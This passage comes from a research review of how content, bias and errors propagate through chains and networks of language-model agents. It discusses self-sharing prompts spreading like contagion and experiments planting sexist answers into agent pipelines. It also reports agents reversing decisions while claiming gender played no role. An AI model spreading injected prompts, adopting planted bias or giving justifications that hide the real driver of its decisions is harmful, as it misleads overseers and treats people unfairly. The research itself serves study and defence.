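
Showing every receiver the original text as well would limit the drift. If the share of 0.7 is divided equally between the previous version and the original, the original's weight never falls below about 0.54, however long the chain. The mathematics is the same as for Friedkin and Johnsen's stubborn agent, with the original text in place of the agent's starting opinion. This is a reason to give each agent the whole original request, as some business systems do. In Liu's experiments, agents passed on short notes about the hidden rules of a game. In the games with the greatest loss, writing each note from the full record recovered 70% to 82% of the loss. That supports the prediction that repeated summarising loses evidence, but it doesn't show that the notes drifted towards a leaning.

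The chain equation can't describe every kind of change. It always brings two different stances closer together, but Liu, Bien and colleagues found in *Stance Drift* that a language model often turned moderate positions on either side into extreme ones. It also uses the same λ for every text, though a well-supported recommendation may survive a rewrite much better than a passing remark. A rewrite may also change the subject, which a single number for stance can't record.

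### Following the majority

When agents average their opinions, a small committed group can gradually move the others. Akbar and colleagues proved that their updating rule can't produce a tipping point, where a slightly larger committed group causes a sudden change. Tipping points can occur in a model where agents choose between two opinions.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly picked one agent from a group, showed it a list of the opinions that the others held, and asked which of the two it supported. They found that one equation fits the choices well for almost all of the nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions they tried. The probability of choosing opinion A is

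P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The balance of opinion, m, is the number of agents supporting A minus the number supporting B, divided by the total. It is 1 if everyone supports A, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone supports B. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 at 0. The parameter β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. The agents' leaning, h, is positive if they favour A, and an opposing majority cancels it when m = −h. With h = 0.1, an agent is equally likely to choose either opinion when 45% of the group supports A and 55% supports B.

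Suppose h is 0.1 and only 20% of the group supports A, so m is −0.6. If β is 0.5, the next agent has a 38% chance of choosing A, so support for A tends to recover. If β is 2, the chance is 12%, and support tends to fall further even though every agent leans towards A.

A large group settles when the probability of choosing A equals the share of agents who already support it. That share is (1 + m)/2, and setting it equal to P(m) gives

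m = tanh[β(m + h)]

On a graph, the solutions are the points where the S-shaped curve crosses the diagonal. The curve's slope is never greater than β. If β is 1 or less, there is only one crossing, and a group that leans towards A always ends up with a majority for A. If β is greater than 1 and the leaning is small enough, there are three crossings. The outer two are stable, one with a majority for A and one for B. The middle one is unstable, and it separates the groups that end up with a majority for A from those that end up with a majority for B.

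A stronger leaning towards A brings the middle crossing and the one for B closer together, until they merge and disappear. At that point the curve touches the diagonal without crossing it, so its slope must be 1. The slope at a solution is β(1 − m²), which means that m is −√(1 − 1/β). Substituting this into the previous equation gives the limiting leaning, above which the group can't remain stuck on B:

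h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

Here, artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit is 0.05 for β = 1.2, about 0.27 (0.707 − 0.441) for β = 2, and 0.43 for β = 3, so agents that follow the majority more closely can get stuck in opposition to a stronger leaning.

With β = 2 and h = 0.1, a group can settle at about 99% support for A or about 3%. The dividing line is 40%, so a group that starts at 45% will usually move to A, and one that starts at 35% will usually move to B. The agents in both groups are identical, and each would probably choose A if it saw an even split.

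Outside pressure can push a group across this line. Suppose 50 such agents have settled on A, and someone adds committed agents, which always support B. De Marzo and colleagues extend the equation by counting the committed agents in the balance of opinions that everyone sees. In this example, 14 committed agents would reduce support for A among the original 50 without overturning it, but 15 would tip the group to B.

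If the 15 agents then leave, the group doesn't return to A. Each agent the experimenters pick still sees a list dominated by B, follows it, and so helps preserve the majority the next agent sees, even if no agent remembers the earlier pressure. Reversing the change would take about six agents committed to A. A small group may also return by chance if enough agents choose A in close succession, but this can take a very long time. If the leaning were above 0.27, the group would return without any committed agents.

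Majority-following, unlike averaging, therefore predicts that a gradual increase in committed agents will cause a sudden change, and that the number needed to cause the change will differ from the number needed to reverse it. Agents respond to the balance of opinion they see, which may not match the number of agents on each side. If 10 agents on one side post four times as often as the 40 on the other, a reader who counts posts will see an even split.

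De Marzo and colleagues' agents saw only labels such as "cats" and "dogs", without reasons. They had no memory, and the list they saw didn't include their own previous choice. An agent that can read arguments may resist a large majority whose reasons are weak, or join a small minority that has a strong one. The equation also assumes that every agent reads all the others and must choose one of two opinions, so a position can't be diluted.

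### Contagion

Some messages, such as a prompt that includes a request to share it, spread because each receiver passes them on. Flache and colleagues distinguish this kind of contagion from social influence because it works in one direction. An agent that carries a message can pass it to an agent that lacks it, but contact with that agent doesn't make the first one lose the message.

The average number of new carriers that each carrier produces is

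R = c × p × s

The number of carriers grows if R = cps is greater than 1 and shrinks if it is less than 1. Here c is the number of agents that read the message from one carrier while it keeps passing the message on, p is the infection rate, and s is the share of agents that aren't immune. At an infection rate of 0.5 with no immune agents, the number of carriers grows only if c is greater than 2. If half the agents are immune, c must be greater than 4.

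Topology matters because it limits how many contacts each agent has. In a chain, each agent has only one reader, so R can't exceed 1. With an infection rate of 0.5, a message has about a 3% chance of surviving five hops. In a fully connected group of 50, every carrier has 49 readers, so even an infection rate of 0.03 allows the number of carriers to grow. In a star, the average number of contacts is misleading, because an immune central agent can stop a message that would spread quickly if that agent caught it.

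Seeing a message pass through a few hops isn't enough to show that R is above 1. If R is 0.8, 10 initial carriers will on average produce 8 new ones, then about 6, then 5, and a total of 50 agents will have carried the message by the time it dies out. A message with R above 1 can also disappear early. If each carrier has three contacts and the infection rate is 0.5, R is 1.5, but a message that starts with one carrier still has a 24% chance of dying out. An experiment therefore needs to measure contacts and infection rates over many runs to estimate R.

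Growth slows as the message runs out of new receivers. In the simplest version of this process, called logistic growth, the share of agents that become carriers in one round is

r × i × (1 − i)

Here i is the share of agents that already carry the message, and r is the number of new carriers each carrier would produce per round if nobody else had the message. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 agents carry it, and every carrier reaches two agents per round at an infection rate of 0.5, so r is 1. Over nine rounds, the number of carriers rises to 20, 39, 77, 149, 275, 474, 724, 924 and 994. It almost doubles each round at first, because nearly every contact is with a new receiver. The largest increase, about 250 in one round, comes when almost half the agents already carry the message. After that, growth slows because most contacts are with agents that already have it.

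In this example, carriers never stop passing the message on. If each carrier passed it on for only one round, it would have two contacts in total and R would be exactly 1, so each carrier would produce one new carrier on average. An agent that saves the message to a file and rereads it every day could therefore spread it much further than one that loses it when a conversation ends, even if their infection rates are the same. If agents lose the message after a while but can catch it again, the number of carriers stops growing before every agent has the message. With R = 1.5, growth stops when about a third of agents are carriers, because only two thirds of contacts are then with agents that could catch the message, and 1.5 × 2/3 is 1.

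A single infection rate can hide differences between receivers. A rate of 0.5 could mean that every agent accepts the message half the time, or that half always accept it and the rest never do. With repeated exposure, every agent could eventually accept the message in the first case, but only half could in the second. The model also treats each exposure as independent and ignores reasons. But an agent might reject a message from one sender and accept it after five others have endorsed it, which would be closer to majority-following.

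The simplest contagion model also assumes that every copy is identical, whereas language models often rewrite what they pass on. If one rewrite in five drops the request to share the message, an infection rate of 0.5 falls to 0.4, and growth requires more than 2.5 contacts instead of more than 2. A rewrite could also make the message more persuasive and so spread faster than the original. The infection rate of the first version alone could therefore be a poor predictor of how far the message will spread.

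## Experiments in which models rewrite each other's text

Researchers can use a transmission chain to measure how much rewriting changes a message, and in which direction. They give a model a text and an instruction, such as to rephrase it, then pass the output to the next model with the same instruction. They score each version for properties such as tone or accuracy. Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in 1932 to study people. Each model usually sees only the latest version, so a detail that one version leaves out is lost unless a later model happens to guess it.

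In most of these chains, each step uses a fresh copy of the same model. From the second step on, the model is rewriting its own output, so these chains show how its tendencies change a text that someone else wrote. Only some of the studies include a chain that mixes models, which is needed to test whether one model's style persists in another model's rewrite.

### The telephone-game study

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, introduced a way to estimate attractors in such chains. They tested six models, all now dated, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Llama 3. The models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. The researchers started from 20 human-written scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments, and ran five chains of 50 steps for every combination of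 text, model and instruction, for a total of 1,800 chains.

Software scored each version on toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. Toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, was scored from 0 to 1, and positivity from −1 to 1. The difficulty score estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need, based on sentence length and the share of long words.

To locate an attractor, Perez and colleagues compared each chain's final score with the score of its initial text and fitted a straight line:

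final score = I + s × initial score

Differences between the initial texts survive in full if s is 1, while the initial text doesn't affect the expected result if s is 0. The attractor's strength is 1 − s, and its position is I/(1 − s), the score at which the line predicts no change. Suppose that texts with an initial positivity of 0 end at 0.3 on average, and those with an initial positivity of 1 end at 0.5 on average. Then I is 0.3 and s is 0.2, so the attractor has a strength of 0.8 and a position of 0.375.

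These strengths are cumulative over 50 hops. In the chain equation, where λ is the share that survives one hop, s equals λ⁵⁰. If a model preserves 95% of a text's distance from the attractor at each hop, less than 8% of that distance remains after 50 hops, which gives a strength of 0.92. A pull too weak to notice in a single rewrite can therefore largely determine the result of a long chain.

Open-ended instructions gave the strongest attractors. Attractor strength was 0.22 to 0.42 higher (95% credible interval) when models continued a text than when they rephrased it, and intermediate when they wrote a new text inspired by the old one. In a further test with Llama 3 8B, attractors for every measured property except length grew stronger as the requested changes went from "very minor" to "radical".

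The results also differed by property. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost zero. Rephrasing largely preserved the variation in positivity between texts, while the other two instructions made texts more positive. Difficulty could stay the same after one rewrite but change dramatically after many. The model with the least toxic output after one rewrite did not always have the least toxic output later. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at first, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic.

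By this definition, every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because random errors in scoring the initial texts also flatten the fitted line. For both Llama models, the final positivity scores formed two clusters, so a single line fitted to all of them may place the attractor between the clusters, where few texts end up. These problems are less likely to explain the differences between instructions, because all three sets of chains started from the same texts.

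One example shows what these scores can miss. A Vietnam veteran's furious comment called someone "no friend of mine" and a "blow-hard". After GPT-3.5 continued the text 50 times, it had become a tribute to a dead friend. The inspiration chain ended with advice on building authentic relationships. After 50 rephrasings, the comment read like a polite letter, but the writer was still ending the friendship and accusing the other person of arrogance.

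Perez and colleagues also ran chains that alternated between Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The attractor of these mixed chains often lay between the two models' own attractors, as the chain equation predicts, but not always. Both models' habits evidently shaped the result, and in some cases the combination had an effect that could not have been predicted from either model's own attractor.

### Translation and the loss of facts

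In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. They took 150 texts each from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. They measured accuracy by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the individual claims in each new version against the original.

The losses depended heavily on the language. In the news articles, accuracy fell roughly four to five times as fast through Thai as through French, with both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. One Thai chain began with a lorry driver fined because slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. In the version after ten rounds, a bus was fined. In the version after 50, the bus received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had struck it. Accumulated errors, rather than any bias toward the driver, had turned the party at fault into the victim.

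In the mixed chains, software picked Llama or Mistral at random for each translation. Through Thai, the mixed chain lost facts almost as fast as Mistral alone and about twice as fast as Llama alone. Through French, it also did about as badly as Mistral. Including Llama did little to reduce the loss, perhaps because it had no access to the original text and could not restore facts that Mistral had dropped.

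However, mixing models isn't always harmful. Adding a third model, Gemma 2 9B, slightly slowed the loss when each round went through both French and Thai. But in chains that rephrased 30 news articles, the text moved further from the original with Llama and Mistral together than with either alone, and further still when Gemma was added. These scores measure only how far a text has moved, so they can't show which model's style the final versions had.

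Stricter instructions and a lower temperature both reduced the damage. Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level.

### Loops and repetition

A chain can stay level because it has reached wording that the model keeps reproducing. The same four researchers and a new colleague studied such end points in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026). In a Markovian chain, each version depends only on the one before it. If a model always picks the most probable token, it rewrites a given sentence the same way every time, so once any sentence recurs, the chain repeats the same cycle forever.

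This typically happened within a few steps. Starting from the same sentence, Qwen2.5 7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", while Llama 3.1 8B alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue". Both chains preserved the meaning, but each model's habits determined the wording.

With some randomness, the wording kept changing. GPT-4o mini produced an average of 24 to 31 different sentences per chain over 50 steps, depending on the type of text, and 104 to 163 over 500 steps. Between 66% and 76% of the 500-step chains were still producing new sentences in their last 50 steps. This is compatible with the attractors in the telephone-game study, because the wording of a sentence can keep changing while its positivity or difficulty stays about the same.

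Geng and colleagues also alternated GPT-4o mini with a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Some sentences still recurred, so changing the model at every step doesn't prevent repetition. Their count of distinct sentences doesn't measure which model's phrasing prevailed.

Whole exchanges can also become repetitive. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025), Mistral Nemo 12B and Llama 2 13B took turns continuing each other's text. Both were base models, which have had no training to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Each received only the other's latest output, without any instruction, and continued it with at most 50 tokens. The 50 exchanges each began with a different sentence, and 35 fell into repetition within 25 turns. One began with train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended as a list of local places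 the narrator liked to visit, such as the grocery store and the bank.

In this experiment, the sender's text strongly influenced the receiver. Once one model began repeating a phrase, the other tended to repeat it too, but only because both models readily continued patterns. The experiment didn't test each model with a copy of itself, so it can't show whether pairing different models made loops more or less likely. Base models are also especially prone to repetition, and chatbots may behave differently.

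### From caution to confidence

A phrase such as "likely" or "critics argue" affects how much a reader trusts a claim. Removing it changes the framing even if every figure in the text stays correct.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested this in *Lost Before Translation* with chains of 100 steps, all using Gemini 3.0 Flash. They instructed the model to share the important parts of a text with the next AI agent. In one experiment, they ran 100 chains from an invented news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. Of the 26 details they tracked, an average of 8.8 survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names and the project's cost tended to last, while hedges, quotations and survey figures disappeared quickly.

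The original story included a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase" and a survey in which 27% of residents opposed the plan. A version that keeps the $4.7 million and the council's approval but drops these details makes the plan look less contested, although nothing in it is false. Asking the model at the end to present the text to a human reader restored almost none of what had been lost.

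Chains can also make an overconfident text more cautious. When Ghafouri and Ferrara started chains from texts with different levels of certainty, the texts converged on moderate confidence, so tentative ones tended to become firmer. Emotional texts became calmer, especially those expressing moral anger or similar feelings. This convergence suggests that the rewriting model's tendencies mattered more than the original writer's tone. The experiment used only one model and one instruction, so it can't show how far other models share this default. Human readers rated the relayed texts as more credible and polished than the originals but remembered their facts less well.

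A pipeline can also make a claim look firmer when each stage builds on the last. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) used four GPT-4o mini agents to turn company filings into a financial report. A researcher, the only agent that saw the filings, extracted figures. An analyst then calculated changes and ratios, a writer produced a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checked it for consistency. Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the researcher's output, mostly by raising or lowering amounts by 15% to 40%.

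They illustrate the process with Boeing's cost of goods sold. The analyst calculates an 8.3% annual increase from a false figure of $71.2 billion, which anyone could check by looking it up. The writer then interprets the increase as "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the analysis as sound.

The errors became harder to detect. Without access to the filings, GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of the false figures in the researcher's output, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% in the reviewer's. A program that compared the numbers with the source material detected 91.9% at the first stage and 67.1% at the last.

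These rates measure how easily a checker could find the errors, not how confident the prose sounded. Part of the decline may also come from figures that dropped out of the text. When Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, only 60.7% of the false figures remained in the final report. Each pipeline used a single model throughout, and much of the change in framing came from the assigned roles. An agent told to write a professional narrative will put numbers into a story, whatever style the previous agent used.

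Adding a check against the source after each of the first three stages cut the share of false figures in the final report to 16.2%. With a single check at the end, the share was 58.4%, but this comparison overstates the benefit of checking early because the final check could not correct the errors it found.

The check after the researcher caught 75.4% of the false figures, while the one after the writer caught 10.7%. Singh and Pawar conclude that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery once they are part of a narrative. However, the low rate is partly due to the earlier checks, which had removed many of the errors and left only 24.6% of the planted figures in the writer's text.

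### How much the instruction explains

If a chain's outcome depends on its instruction, the result may reflect the prompt more than the models. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) raises this objection in an audit of 576 studies that simulated social behaviour with language models. Six recent models classified 50.6% of the studies' instructions as steering agents towards the expected result. They also correctly guessed the experiment's purpose from the instructions alone in 65.2% of cases.

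The audit's researchers then repeated a 2025 telephone experiment by Liu et al., who had told 15 agents to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". When the audit's researchers removed that phrase, the message drifted from its original meaning significantly faster. They also found no significant difference between chains with agents told to be as inaccurate as possible and chains with no instruction about accuracy. They concluded that the message had stayed accurate in the original study because of the prompt.

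The faster drift after the phrase was removed supports this conclusion. The comparison with deliberately inaccurate agents is much weaker evidence. Its estimated difference was larger than the one for removing the phrase (0.044 against 0.011), but too imprecise to be statistically significant (p = 0.079). The lack of significance doesn't show that agents with no instruction about accuracy behave like agents trying to be inaccurate.

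The objection most weakens claims about human society, which are the audit's main concern. For transfer between models, the instruction is part of what needs studying, because nearly every pipeline has one. Different models given identical instructions also ended up with different wording or positivity, which the prompt alone can't explain. The telephone-game study gave its agents little indication of its purpose, since its request to rephrase a text was ordinary and didn't mention a chain. Ghafouri and Ferrara, by contrast, told their agents that the text came from one AI agent and would go to another.

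Better instructions also have limits. In Liu's chains of handoff notes, asking writers to record their evidence or keep a structured list of what they knew made little difference. An instruction can encourage a model to preserve what it reads, but the model still can't recover information that the previous version left out.

### Political and moral stance

In the chains, changes in tone, style and certainty seem to come mostly from the receiving models' habits, and the instruction determines how much those habits can alter the text. The same may not be true of stance. A text can become politer, as the veteran's comment did, and still take the same side, and scores for toxicity and positivity don't measure whether it has switched sides.

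Ghafouri and Ferrara came closest to testing political stance, using texts with competing political arguments of different strengths. The models kept the strong arguments and dropped weaker but valid ones. A balanced briefing on home working could therefore plausibly end up favouring the side with the stronger arguments, even if no model in the chain preferred that side. So the survival of individual arguments doesn't show that a model's political leaning slanted the text.

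Stance might even become more extreme while tone becomes milder, since GPT-5.4 recovered extreme stances far more reliably than moderate ones in Liu and colleagues' experiment. It recovered strong disagreement 98.2% of the time and plain disagreement 13.6% of the time. If these rates held for ten rounds, strong disagreement would have about an 83% chance of surviving every round, and plain disagreement almost none.

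That calculation goes well beyond the experiment, which had only one round. Rephrasing may also preserve mild positions better, because the model doesn't have to reduce a text to one of five labels and then write a new argument from it. To find out, researchers could start chains from matched texts for and against the same proposals, pass them through different models and score the stance after each rewrite. To test whether moral priorities transfer, they would also have to ask the last model questions that the text didn't address.

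## Experiments with a bias planted in a decision pipeline

A yes-or-no decision is easier to track from model to model than the stance of a rewritten text. Experimenters can replace one agent's answer with a biased one written in advance, then run the same system with and without the replacement. This comparison shows the effect of the bias more clearly than a chain of rewrites does, because in a chain the text changes at every step in ways nobody controls.

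Chataigner and colleagues used this design in groups of five agents that all ran on the same model. Every agent read a short profile of a person, answered a question with true or false, and justified the answer in at most 50 words. The three questions were whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether they would reoffend within two years, and whether they would return to hospital within 30 days. Each question had 1,000 cases, 250 for each combination of sex and actual outcome, so each outcome was equally common among men and women. The planted answer was true for every man and false for every woman. It came with a crude justification, such as "It is well known that women don't earn that much money."

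A more familiar way to plant a bias is to instruct an agent to be biased, but then the experimenter doesn't control what the agent writes. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used such instructions in a pipeline where one agent wrote an explanation and another made a prediction. DeepSeek 3.2's bias score was 0.160 when the predicting agent was told to favour women and −0.067 when the explaining agent was. For Gemini 3, the scores were 0.071 and 0.018. The explaining agents may have left the bias out of their text, or the predicting agents may have read it and ignored it. Replacing the answer removes that uncertainty, because the experimenter knows what the next agent reads.

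### Counting the decisions that change

Chataigner and colleagues call the share of an agent's decisions that differ between the two runs its decision divergence:

D = (1/N) Σ δ(r(x), r̃(x))

N is the number of cases, r(x) is the agent's decision on case x without the planted answer, and r̃(x) is its decision with it. The function δ is 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match.

Divergence ignores direction, so they also measure bias adoption:

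BA = D⁺ − D⁻

D⁺ is the share of cases in which the decision changed to match the planted answer, and D⁻ is the share in which the decision changed to contradict that answer.

Suppose an agent predicts the incomes of five women and five men. Without planted answers, it predicts high incomes for three women and three men. After reading the planted answers, it changes two women from high to low, one woman from low to high, and one man from low to high. Four of the ten decisions changed, so divergence is 0.4. Three changes followed the planted answers and one went against them, so adoption is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Adoption also equals the increase in the share of decisions that agree with the planted answers, which rose from five in ten to seven in ten.

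Models sometimes change their answers from one run to the next even when nothing has been planted, so Chataigner and colleagues also compared pairs of runs without a planted answer. Qwen3-8B and the two Gemma models hardly varied. When agents worked in sequence, Qwen3.5-9B changed 16% to 39% of its decisions, depending on the task, so planting an answer made no visible difference.

### Topology and position

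The experiments covered five topologies. In the chain, the fifth agent's decision is final. The cycle adds a step in which the first agent reads the fifth agent's answer and revises its own. In the star, the central agent answers first, the four outer agents respond, and the central agent then decides. In the fully connected network, all five agents answer at once and then revise their answers twice. The mesh works the same way, but each agent reads only three others. The fully connected network and the mesh both decide by majority vote.

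The results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over the three tasks, were:

| Topology | Agent whose answer they replaced | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Four of the five | 12% on average |
| Mesh | Four of the five | 10% on average |
| Star | Central agent | 27% among outer agents, 22% in the central agent's final decision |
| Star | One to three outer agents | Almost none |
| Star | All four outer agents | 13.5% in the final decision |
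| Chain | First | 25% at the second agent |
| Chain | Second | 32% at the third agent |
| Cycle | Fourth | 28% in the final decision |
| Cycle | Fifth | 14% in the final decision |

Replacing one to three answers had little effect in the fully connected network and the mesh, where an agent weighs a planted answer against several ordinary ones and usually against its own earlier decision. In the chain, the planted answer is the only other opinion the next agent sees. The star combines both situations, since its four outer agents read only the central agent, which reads all of them.

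The effect usually shrank as it passed along a chain, so planting the answer later had a larger average effect on the agents that followed. For Gemma-4-26B, average divergence rose from 17% when Chataigner and colleagues replaced the first agent's answer to 30% when they replaced the fourth's. Part of this rise occurs because only one agent follows the fourth, whereas the average after a change to the first answer includes an agent four steps away.

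In the cycle, the first agent changed its final decision half as often when it read the planted answer directly from the fifth agent as when the answer was planted in the fourth agent and the fifth had responded to it. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that open sexism is easier to recognise and resist than a bias that another agent has reworded. But agents in the chain often changed their decisions after reading the same open sexism. The difference may be that the first agent in a cycle has its own earlier decision to return to, which a reworded argument sometimes overturns but a crude one may not.

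An agent's record of its own decisions can also preserve a bias. In the fully connected network, the researchers replaced four agents' answers in the first round, so the planted answer appeared in those agents' histories as their own. These four agents changed about 16.5% of their decisions in the next round. Qwen3-8B agents that only read the planted answer from others changed far fewer.

Divergence also varied by task. In chains, Qwen3-8B's divergence reached 41% for reoffending and 44% for hospital readmission but only 15% for income. Chataigner and colleagues think models may recognise stereotypes about women's pay more readily than those about women's health, but they didn't test this.

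### Four patterns of response

Divergence and adoption together distinguish four patterns, and which one appears depends on both the model and the topology. Gemma-4-26B was insensitive in the fully connected network and the mesh, where few of its decisions changed. Gemma-4-12B was unsettled in the chain and the cycle, where many of its decisions changed but in no overall direction. Qwen3-8B adopted the bias. When agents worked in sequence, Gemma-4-26B counteracted the bias, and its decisions moved away from the planted answers.

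The researchers tested whether any planted text would have moved Qwen3-8B in the same direction by replacing the sexist answers with arbitrary ones, justified by criminal record, education or medical history. The arbitrary answers often changed more decisions than the sexist ones had, but with almost no net shift towards the sexist answers. Reading another agent's answer was therefore enough to change the model's decisions, and the content of that answer determined the direction of the change.

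The agents' explanations were a poor guide to why their decisions had changed. Chataigner and colleagues read the justifications in 50 randomly chosen income cases where a correct decision had changed in the direction of the bias. For women, agents dismissed capital gains and education that they had previously treated as good evidence of a high income. For men, they accepted evidence that they had previously found too weak. Some agents wrote that gender should play no part and reversed the decision anyway. A reviewer who looked only for sexist language would therefore miss some of the effect. The sample can't show how often agents reject gender as a factor but still make a biased reversal, because it included only changed decisions.

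The experiment is good evidence that one agent's answer can change another's decision, but weaker evidence about how far ordinary bias spreads. All five agents ran on the same relatively small model and did the same task, and few real agents would justify a decision as crudely as the planted text did. Agents might resist a subtler bias less, or the bias might be too weak to change much.

### Changes that a vote conceals

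Suppose all five agents predict a high income for a woman, and two of them change their predictions after reading a planted answer. The vote goes from 5–0 to 3–2, so the outcome stays the same even though 40% of the agents changed their decisions. In the mesh, with four answers replaced in the second round, Qwen3-8B's agents changed 10% of their decisions on average, but only 5% of the group's outcomes changed.

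The reverse problem is that an auditor who looks only at fairness statistics for the final decisions can miss changes in the decisions about individual people. One such statistic is the gap between men and women in how often the system answers "true" when that is the correct answer. With Qwen3-8B, planting the bias widened that gap by up to 70 percentage points in the chain and 61 in the cycle, compared with at most 25 in the fully connected network. But with Gemma-4-12B in a chain, the planted answer reversed up to 20% of final decisions while the gap barely changed. The reversals cancelled out in the statistic because some corrected errors while others introduced them, or because they affected men and women alike.

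### Bias that grows with nothing planted

For *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) rewrote 70 scenarios from a test by Anthropic so that each offered a choice among three people who differed in age, gender and race. One scenario asks which of three patients, aged 50, 80 and 90, should have priority for a kidney. Each agent divides a probability of 1 among the three people, gives a reason, and passes its reasoning on, and nobody replaces its answer.

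Li and colleagues treat an equal split as unbiased and measure departures from it with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. With three options, the coefficient equals two thirds of the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities. A split of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 scores 0.267, and one of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.4.

In a chain of four DeepSeek-V3 agents with identical instructions, the average score rose from 0.133 to 0.186, which means the gap between the most and least favoured person widened from about 20 percentage points to 28. Scores rose by 22% to 65% for seven of the eight models tested. They fell by 20% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, although Li and colleagues describe the growth as consistent.

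They also gave the agents professions, such as doctor and lawyer, or functions, such as analyst and summariser. Other arrangements passed text forward through layers of agents. In the spindle, a judge's reasoning goes to two specialists, then to a summariser, then to two more specialists and a final summariser. In the parallel and fully connected versions, four specialists stand between a judge and a summariser. Their scores give the following changes from the first agent to the last:

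| Arrangement | Average over eight models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, identical agents | +34% | −20% to +65% |
| Chain, professions | +28% | −11% to +75% |
| Chain, functions | +50% | +12% to +103% |
| Chain, professions and functions | +73% | +40% to +109% |
| Parallel | +58% | +2% to +97% |
| Fully connected | +65% | +8% to +117% |
| Spindle | +85% | +33% to +133% |

In these figures, bias grew more in the spindle than in the fully connected arrangement for seven of the eight models. It also grew slightly more, on average, even in a chain with the same first and last roles. Li and colleagues, however, write that the fully connected arrangement often produced the strongest growth. The number of connections seems to matter less than how many times an agent summarises what came before. In the chain of functions, an agent told to reflect on the earlier analyses lowered the bias score for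 six of the eight models, and the summariser after it raised the score for all eight.

The agents in that comparison differ in role as well as position, and a summariser might give more lopsided answers than a judge even if it had read nothing. The chain of identical agents avoids this problem because its first and fourth agents differ only in what they have read. It provides the study's best evidence that reading earlier reasoning makes answers more extreme, much as a confident story was added to the figures in Singh and Pawar's financial reports. Chains of DeepSeek models also became more extreme when each agent read all the earlier reasoning than when it read only the previous agent's.

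It is less clear whether the growing preferences are prejudice. The instructions told agents to consider age, race and gender. Preferring a 50-year-old to a 90-year-old for a kidney may reflect how many years each is likely to live, and an equal split would be a strange ideal in that case. In another scenario, about whether a website should suspend a user's account, the agents had to choose which of three users to "prioritise". DeepSeek-R1's preference for a 100-year-old woman rose from 0.5 to 0.7 along the chain, but it is hard to tell whether this meant prioritising her for leniency or for suspension. Still, the final answers of a DeepSeek-V3 chain favoured younger people, women and Black people across the 70 scenarios, so the preferences weren't random.

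Li and colleagues also tried adding a sentence that many readers would consider harmless. A Gemini model assigned three visa applicants, aged 40, 60 and 90, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. After the researchers added that young people often produce innovative achievements, the first agent gave the 40-year-old 0.6 and the next three each gave 0.7. Most of that increase came from the sentence itself. The later agents added only 0.1, which is less dramatic than the "rapid echo chamber effect" that the paper describes.

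### Preferences among models that judge each other

Agents can also influence each other by grading. Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, gave each of three agents a set of weights for five reasoning strategies, such as working step by step or citing evidence. In every round, an agent answered a task twice, once with each of two strategies drawn according to its weights. Another agent picked the better answer. Software then raised the winning strategy's weight by 8%, lowered the losing strategy's by 4%, and rescaled the weights to add up to 1.

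The agent whose weights changed received only the evaluator's verdict of A or B, not its reasons, and the software used that verdict to update the weights. One model still influenced another, but the process was more like training than reading a briefing.

After 20 rounds, Liu measured how far the weights had moved relative to their original size. The result, γ, is the influence of one agent on another. For three agents, the influences form a matrix with a 1 on the diagonal for each agent's influence on itself. If every influence between different agents were 0.2, the matrix would be:

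| | From agent 1 | From agent 2 | From agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To agent 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| To agent 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| To agent 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

If all three agents begin with a slight excess preference of 0.01 for one strategy, multiplying by the matrix gives each of them 0.01 + 0.002 + 0.002 = 0.014, then 0.0196, and so on. The pattern keeps its proportions and grows by a factor of 1.4 each time, so 1.4 is an eigenvalue of the matrix. Other patterns have smaller eigenvalues, so this one dominates after many rounds. The preference grows if the largest eigenvalue is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

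The test is sound for a matrix that describes how preferences change from round to round. But Liu's diagonal largely determines the outcome in advance. If agents keep all of their own preference and add something from the others, any mutual influence pushes the largest eigenvalue above 1. In DeGroot's averaging model, each row adds to 1, so the largest eigenvalue is exactly 1 and a shared preference doesn't grow. Liu acknowledges the problem and recommends setting the diagonal to 0 in future. With that change, the largest eigenvalue in the example falls to 0.4 and the preference fades.

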